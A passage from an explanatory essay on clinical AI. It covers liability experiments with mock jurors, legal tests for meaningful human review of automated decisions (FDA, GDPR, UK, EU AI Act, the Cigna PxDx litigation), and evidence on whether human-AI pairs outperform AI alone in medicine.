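Lawsuits take years and most settle, so researchers have studied legal pressure by asking people to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment, run in March 2020. Its result surprised some legal scholars, who had expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI.

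Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. Her physician accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her either way, so the advice was bad if the physician had accepted it and good if the physician had rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

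Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with physicians at four German university hospitals. German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, so the physicians' views matter there more than those of laypeople. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more reasonable. (The published figure of 60.07 for one group of German physicians is a misprint, and the table corrects it to 6.07.)

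| Dose given | System's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, both the standard and the nonstandard dose scored 1.22 points higher when the system had recommended them than when it had recommended the other dose. Giving standard treatment added 0.68 points. For these participants, whether the physician had agreed with the system mattered more than whether she had followed normal practice.

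Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. But in the 2023 American sample, agreeing with the system raised a physician's rating by only 0.42 points. The researchers had changed the wording of the question and recruited people differently, so attitudes may have changed less than the figures did. In all three later groups, a physician who received a nonstandard recommendation got about the same rating whether she accepted or rejected it. Physicians had the clearest incentive to follow the system when it recommended standard care.

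A missed diagnosis seems to produce a stronger reaction. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient. That share was half when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when the system had found it.

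It is partly fair to judge the last radiologist more harshly. She had a warning the others did not have, and she should be able to say why she dismissed it. But jurors hear only about the one flag that turned out to be right, not the false alarms she correctly dismissed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a related hindsight problem, in which an abnormality can look so obvious once someone points it out that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

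Knowing a system's error rates can help jurors put a case in context. When both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the system's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. If a radiologist had instead dismissed a correct flag, it would help to know how many of the system's flags are false alarms, because a mistaken dismissal looks much less careless if half of them are.

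How the radiologist worked also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors in which the system always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75 percent found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 percent when she read it both before and after. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra reading from the effect of her forming her own view first. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the system also misses the abnormality.

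### The incentive to agree

In all these experiments, participants judge cases in which a patient has already been harmed. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely harm is. Suppose that following a recommendation would harm 6 patients in 100 and that jurors would find against the doctor in half of those cases. She would lose 3 cases. If rejecting it would harm only 4 patients but jurors would find against her in three quarters of those cases, she would also lose 3. At these rates, rejecting the advice would be better for patients if it prevented any harm at all, but legally safer for the doctor only if it prevented more than a third of the harm.

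The shares in this example come from the missed brain bleed, and most harmed patients never sue, so the real effect may be much smaller. But doctors may respond to their fear of being sued as well as to the actual risk. Grayson Baird, a researcher on both radiology experiments, described the radiologist's position this way: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

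A radiologist who agrees with a false alarm is usually not sued. She orders another scan, which comes back clear. The patient bears the worry and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost of the scan. Doctors can act on motives unrelated to the evidence about the patient. Fear of liability can lead them to accept flags they believe are wrong, and concern for their reputation can lead them to override advice they believe is right.

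### What hospitals and developers must answer for

If a clinician can answer only for what she could know and do, other people have to answer for the rest. Habli and colleagues want assessments of moral responsibility for harm to include developers and safety engineers. They also say that nobody involved, including the clinician, fully meets the traditional conditions for being responsible for the system's decisions. That makes it more important to specify what each person did control.

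Developers choose the system's training data, its target outcome and the people they test it on. They have to answer for those choices and for any failure to tell buyers where the system goes wrong. The hospital decides whether to buy the system, whether to test it on local patients, how much time to give staff for questioning its advice, and what the rules are for overriding it. If the hospital replaces a scanner and the system begins to miss clots, a doctor may see one missed clot and think it bad luck. The hospital can compare hundreds of results, so it should answer for not noticing the change.

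In other industries, developers often write a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Habli and colleagues think medical AI needs safety cases that people keep updating, because clinicians change how they work once they have the system. A safety case might assume that a doctor examines every recommendation. If the share she rejects falls sharply over two years, the hospital should check whether she still examines them all.

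Such failures can be difficult to prove in court. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that the cause of an error is hard to establish when nobody can see how a system reached its result. A patient might show that the program missed the clot but not that poor testing was the reason.

Spreading responsibility also risks letting everyone blame someone else. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how hospitals in England and Wales handle this with human teams. Each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, though other members of the team may remain liable for their own part of a decision. The same arrangement would suit decisions made with software. One named person would have to explain the decision to the patient, and could get answers from the hospital and the developer without taking the blame for their mistakes.

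### Records that let others reconstruct the decision

To give that explanation months later, she needs a record. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) points out that a system's account of its output is only material for the account a professional must give of her own action. Ordinary notes may not contain enough for this. Procter and colleagues cite the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's study of a psychiatric clinic whose files seemed full of gaps. Staff could read the files easily because they knew the patients, their colleagues and the clinic's routines. An investigator who was not there would lack that knowledge.

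For a decision like Dr. Parker's, a usable record would contain:

- the version of the software, and the data it received, including what was missing
- the output exactly as it appeared on her screen, with the time and the error rates known at that date
- her own view before she saw the output, if she formed one
- what she checked, what the patient told her and wanted, and her reason for the final decision, whether she agreed with the system or not

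Partial records can be unfair to the person who made the decision. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store AI findings on the images. If the archive keeps a correct flag but not the radiologist's reason for dismissing it, or the number of false alarms that week, it preserves only the evidence against her. Knowing this, she may start to agree with flags to protect herself from blame.

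More documentation also takes time away from checking, and a doctor in a hurry can paste the same sentence into every record. Hospitals could collect the first two items automatically and ask clinicians for only a line or two about the others. Recording the time of each entry helps distinguish a reason the clinician had when deciding from one she thought of after a complaint.

If the hospital also keeps the old version of the software, investigators can rerun the case with the referral letter that PE-TER never received and see whether PE-TER still recommends the full dose. If the recommendation changes, the hospital and the developer have to explain why the letter never reached the system. If it stays the same, they have to explain why a serious bleed the week before made no difference. Separately, Dr. Parker has to say whether she had the letter and the time to read it.

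## When does the law treat a human's approval as a human decision?

If Dr. Parker had no time to read the referral letter, her signature on the order is poor evidence that she made the decision. Signatures still matter in law because some rules apply only when software decides and others only when a person does. An American company can avoid having its program regulated as a medical device if doctors can check the program's advice for themselves. A health insurer in California breaks the law if software rather than a doctor rejects a treatment as unnecessary. Legislators and courts therefore need a way to tell real approval from a formality, and they have chosen quite different tests.

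### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions. The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January:

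- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

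A program that looks for clots on CT scans is a device because it analyses images, even if its results are easy to check. PE-TER could avoid that problem by working from the radiologist's written report and the patient's record, but it recommends a single treatment. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, as support for a professional's judgment, but not a specific treatment output or directive.

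Under an exception in the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend one particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. PE-TER would probably not qualify, since clinical guidelines allow either monitoring or treatment for a clot this small.

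Its developers could switch to a ranked list, but that might not make Dr. Parker any more independent. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists copied far more wrong diagnoses from a ranked list than from a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

The FDA also refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Dr. Parker's patient is stable but has come to an emergency department with a condition that can kill, so lawyers could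 argue either way about whether PE-TER supports a time-critical decision.

The FDA also considers the level of automation, together with urgency, because it is concerned about automation bias. It expects this bias to be worse when people are rushed. A program that prepares an order for signature leaves less opportunity for review than one that only lists the options.

To make review possible, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's general method, the data they used and the validation results. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data. For example, PE-TER's screen could warn that the software had received no referral letter, so Dr. Parker would know to check the letter.

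The test depends on what the maker intends and what the software makes possible, so PE-TER does not become a device if Dr. Parker signs by habit. Software that fails the test is still legal, but its maker has to meet the FDA's device requirements, so a regulator can scrutinize what doctors have no time to check. The arrangement is less convincing for exempt software, which does not get that scrutiny, on the assumption that doctors will check it themselves. The health workers in Nigeria had time to consider each suggestion and still accepted many poor ones.

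### When a score is the decision

European data protection law depends more on what people do with an output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that courts treat the rule as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

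The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid, since a company could pay someone to click "confirm". European regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018, stating that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts after automated fraud signals. Uber's staff had taken part, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

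The question is harder when one organization produces a score and another acts on it. After a lender turned down a loan applicant in Germany, the applicant asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain their poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but argued that lenders made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument. According to Michalsons' summary, an agency that calculates a score automatically is itself making an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

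The judges relied on the facts as described by the German court that referred the case. That court stated that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). The lender had formal authority, but the CJEU considered who had real authority. It also wanted to close a gap in protection. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score if it were treated as having made no decision. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law provides a valid exception for credit scoring.

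By the same reasoning, PE-TER's output could count as the decision in a hospital where doctors sign whatever it recommends. The hospital would then need one of the exceptions, and the limits are stricter for health data. But the CJEU did not say how often a person must agree with a system's output for that to count as strong reliance.

People subject to an automated decision can also ask how it was made, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) the CJEU explained what they are entitled to. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, for instance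 that a customer with the same income but two more years at one address would have passed. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

This is a right to an explanation, not a justification. The customer learns that a recent move lowered the score, but not whether people who have just moved are less likely to pay their phone bills.

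### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

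Failing the test now has milder consequences. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift on 5 February 2026 from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a permissive system with safeguards. Software may now often refuse a loan if the lender informs the applicant, lets the applicant object, and provides a person who can intervene. The test matters more in medicine, because a significant automated decision that uses health data generally still requires the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

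The standard for meaningful involvement is not settled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, updated its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), on 31 March. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the basic expectation that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A doctor who learns of PE-TER's order after the patient has received the drug could not meet that expectation, even if she had the authority to cancel the next dose.

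The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expects final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also define "meaningful" through regulations, which Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organizations to watch for.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

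Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under a separate duty, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

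These rules would give Dr. Parker the means to disagree with PE-TER, but they set no minimum time per case and do not require evidence that she examines any of them. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from a camera image. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and gave hospitals and developers more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The 2024 version of the Act included many medical devices among those products.

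Article 86 of the Act also gives anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organization that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the decision.

However, Article 86 applies only to the individually listed uses, and it does not cover medical devices merely because they are high-risk. A loan applicant could therefore have a right to learn what part a credit score played, while a patient treated on PE-TER's advice might not. Medical law may require her doctor to explain the treatment, but not necessarily the software.

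### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

US health insurers often promise that a doctor will decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna had its doctors reject claims in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. A system called PxDx checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of those Cigna accepted for the procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, a medical director signed the denial without opening the patient's file.

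Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work across all the doctors. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

One patient, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test, and on appeal another of its doctors upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer finally read the record and found the test necessary. Few people went that far, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent would appeal. The company called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care.

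Patients sued, and Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used the system to approve or deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that promising that a medical director will decide does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds.

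At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved them in court. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label should not matter much, because if nobody reads the file, a simple list can determine the outcome of a claim just as much as a complex model can.

Drozd allowed claims about how Cigna reviewed requests to proceed, but dismissed those for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered the treatments. An insurer can therefore break a promise by conducting a sham review, even if a proper review would have led to the same denial. Patients also have to find out whether a denial was automated before they can contest it on that basis. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna presented unrebutted evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it.

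The case is still far from a trial. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, two named plaintiffs remain and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs plan to ask the court on 29 October 2026 to let them represent a wider class of patients. A parallel case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth say the company used a tool called nH Predict to deny elderly patients care after a hospital stay. A company spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the case also depends on plan documents promising that clinicians would decide. In March 2026, a judge ordered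 UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, which may show how its reviewers worked. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence.

California has made its rule more specific. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still approve care automatically, which makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can deprive a patient of treatment. With PE-TER, neither choice is similarly safe, because giving the drug and withholding it can both kill the patient.

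Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits in 2025. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

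### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. An agency can then adopt a faulty system on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes, and blame that person when she does not. Similarly, a hospital could buy PE-TER despite a known weakness and name Dr. Parker as the safeguard.

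In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. A legal power to reject suggestions would not have helped them see which ones were wrong.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for the task at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. He does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

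His pessimism about human reviewers is too general. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who had information of their own, departed from the risk tool's scores more often when those scores were wrong. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task, so legislators have reason to require oversight where it has worked.

Oversight rules also give people a right they can enforce. The patients suing Cigna can challenge the 1.2-second reviews because their plans and California law required a professional to make the decision. Without that requirement, Cigna could have openly used the list alone to decide claims, and the patients could have argued only about whether their plans covered the treatment.

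This defence works only if courts examine how the decision was made instead of just accepting the signature, and it does little for patients who never learn how their insurer decided. Green's demand for evidence would help those patients and is compatible with a right to a human decision. A regulator could bar an insurer from relying on its doctors' signatures until it shows that the doctors catch mistaken denials.

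### Time, information and the power to depart

The laws differ in how much of a reviewer's work they examine:

| Test | Time | Information | Power to depart | Actual departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | Excludes urgent decisions | Basis of the recommendation | Software must not replace or direct judgment | Not part of the test |
| GDPR Article 22 | No fixed minimum | All relevant data | Authority and competence to change the decision | Relevant under SCHUFA |
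| UK 2025 Act | Review before the decision takes effect | Not specified in the Act | Authority to change the decision | Not specified in the Act |
| AI Act Article 14 | No fixed minimum | The system's abilities and limits | Ability to disregard, reverse or stop | Not part of the test |
| California SB 1120 | No fixed minimum | The patient's history and circumstances | Only a professional may deny care | Not part of the test |

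The power to depart from a recommendation is the easiest of these to write into a rule and the easiest to leave unused. Cigna argued that its medical directors could approve or deny each claim, but that would be true even if they never opened a file.

Information matters more, as long as it concerns the particular patient. Dr. Parker could know PE-TER's accuracy and training data and still miss the patient's bleed last week. California's rule would have her review the patient's history, whereas Article 14 focuses on understanding the system. She needs both, because she cannot tell whether PE-TER has already accounted for the bleed unless she knows which records it receives.

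Review time is better evidence that a person did not make a decision than that they did. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that short is strong evidence that the doctors did not review the claims. If a file was open for ten minutes, a doctor could have read it but may not have. A fixed minimum review time would also waste time on easy cases and encourage people to leave files open while they do something else.

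### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

How often people override a system is a record of what they did, but two reviewers can have the same override rate when only one of them is deciding. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject 20, an override rate of 2 percent. The first reads every file and catches 16 of the wrong recommendations. The second reads nothing and rejects 20 at random, so on average he catches less than one.

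A high override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer exercised judgment either. If the second reviewer rejected 300 recommendations at random, he would catch about 6 mistakes and throw out 294 good ones. Requiring a minimum override rate would reward him and push the careful reviewer to reject advice she believed was right.

The same problem affects the test in the SCHUFA judgment. If a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may have examined each applicant's income and debts and found good reasons to refuse. To tell which, a court would have to check how the bank treated applicants with low scores but strong finances. If the bank refused them too, the score was probably decisive.

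Successful appeals are also hard to interpret. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. If true, that is a serious sign of trouble, but the people who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so the figure is not the error rate for all denials. A low number of appeals is equally weak evidence that the denials were right, because many patients give up or pay the bill.

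A regulator could learn more by testing reviewers on past cases where the recommendation is known to have been wrong. An auditor might add 50 such cases to a reviewer's usual queue, each with clear evidence against the recommendation in the file, and make sure the reviewer's decisions on them don't affect any patient. A reviewer who rejects 40 of these recommendations is probably reading the files, while one who rejects only one probably isn't, even if both have the same override rate in their everyday work. The auditor would also need to include sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 mistakes.

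## When would it be better to let the system decide?

Suppose an audit shows that a hospital's doctors reject more good recommendations than bad ones. Patients would then get more correct decisions if the doctors stopped reviewing the system's output. Under the track-record argument, a doctor should defer to a more accurate source, but she still signs off on the decision. The hospital could go further and let the system decide without her, which would also free her time for other patients.

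### People, systems and pairs

Researchers have compared clinicians with formulas since before Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. In 2000, William Grove and his colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Clinicians were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. A hospital that already has a system also needs to know how well clinicians predict after seeing its output.

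*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well the two performed together. To compare results on different scales, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

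Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where people were better than the AI, the pairs beat both (*g* = 0.46 against the people). Where the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54) but still much better than people alone.

In one set of experiments, letting the AI decide would have been better for spotting fake hotel reviews but not for classifying birds. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks. People alone were right 55 percent of the time on the reviews and 81 percent on the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69 percent on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90 percent on the birds, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task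 are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how most hospitals use AI. But many participants were students or people recruited online, and the experiments may not resemble real workplaces. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI pair, because if the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scored higher in a given experiment was probably a little lucky.

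A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A team that only matches the AI takes more time but is no less accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, though they called the evidence highly uncertain.

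The largest analysis so far, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

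UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than those of either alone. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. So where the AI is stronger, involving a person often makes decisions worse than the AI's alone, but not always. The result largely depends on whether the person adds information or only makes the final decision.

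### When overrides cost more than they save

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A clinician overrides it in 120 cases. The system was wrong in 50 of these and right in the other 70, so she corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 70. Her final decisions are right in 900 + 50 − 70 = 880 cases, 20 fewer than the system alone.

She did not do badly. She caught half of the system's 100 mistakes and left more than nine tenths of its correct answers alone. The pair lost accuracy because there were nine times as many correct answers for her to spoil as mistakes for her to catch. If *a* is the system's accuracy, *k* the share of cases she overrides and *r* the share of her overrides that are right, the accuracy of the pair is

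*a* + *k*(2*r* − 1)

The pair therefore beats the system only if more than half of the overrides are right. In this example, 42 percent were.

The more accurate the system is, the harder it is for the clinician to improve on its decisions. The table shows how often she can reject a correct answer before the pair becomes less accurate than the system alone, assuming she always catches half of its mistakes.

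| System's accuracy | Mistakes in 10,000 cases | Mistakes she catches | Correct answers she can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 1 in 1,998 |

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel makes the same point in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, he says, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to make an error than to fix one. At five minutes a case, she would also spend more than 800 hours reviewing the cases in the last row to catch five mistakes.

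But a doctor can override the system less often as it improves. If she overrides it only when she has found something like the referral letter, she may reject almost none of its correct answers.

The arithmetic also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each of the 50 corrections prevents a missed clot and each of the 70 errors leads only to an unnecessary second scan, patients may be better off with the less accurate pair. Her overrides do more good than harm if the average mistake she corrects is more than 1.4 times as harmful as the average mistake she introduces. When there are more than two options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so a hospital has to count corrections and new errors separately.

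### The case for autonomous AI in medicine

In August 2026, Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla applied this reasoning to medicine in *JAMA*. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, lists five cognitive tasks at which they think generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Since a person working with an AI tends to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better of the two, they conclude that AI alone will probably give better care on these tasks than physicians who use AI. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, "maybe many" kinds, by 2030.

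Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a good reason to look closely at the studies they chose.

Medical Economics describes a comparison of Google's system AMIE with physicians in 159 simulated consultations. Physician evaluators rated AMIE's questions about the patient's complaint favourably 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the doctors' questions. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 difficult cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of the cases. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 hard cases about four times as accurately as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

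In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care by physicians. An AI can adjust a dose every day, while a patient may wait weeks for an appointment. A slightly less accurate system could have the same advantage, so accuracy is not the only reason to delegate.

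To support the claim that doctors lower an AI's performance, we need studies that tested physicians, the AI and both together. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists three with scores for each:

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on 6 written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
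| Decisions about care on 5 written cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among 10 suggestions, 302 published cases (PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The model scored highest each time, but its lead over the physicians who used it ranged from 16 points to less than one. The physicians consulted the model while working out their own answers rather than approving or rejecting a finished decision, so the scores do not measure how much harm a doctor with a veto would do.

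Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to expect the gap to grow. Experts discount advice even when they know it is more accurate, and doctors may lose skills as they come to rely on AI. They also point to chess, in which teams of people and computers were once the strongest players but had fallen behind computers alone by 2017. However, a chess program has complete information about the game, and both players agree on what counts as winning. A doctor may have a letter that the program lacks, and the patient may consider a bleed worse than most people do.

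### Simulated patients and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from written cases and actors playing patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol therefore commented that the superiority of AI over doctors "remains unproven". Whoever writes a case has already done part of the doctor's work by choosing which facts to include. Actors also know the symptoms and answer questions about them clearly.

Some newer tests come closer to practice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a study of 76 real emergency patients in which OpenAI's o1, given only text, made the exact or nearly the exact diagnosis in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 percent for physicians. The comment also describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and a model's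 results on other medical tests only moderately predicted how safe its advice was.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, do not always leave patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where diagnoses and treatment plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. The trial tested clinicians who had AI advice and often ignored it, so it cannot show how the AI would have done alone. But Ranji is right that studies of diagnosis cannot replace studies of how patients fare afterwards.

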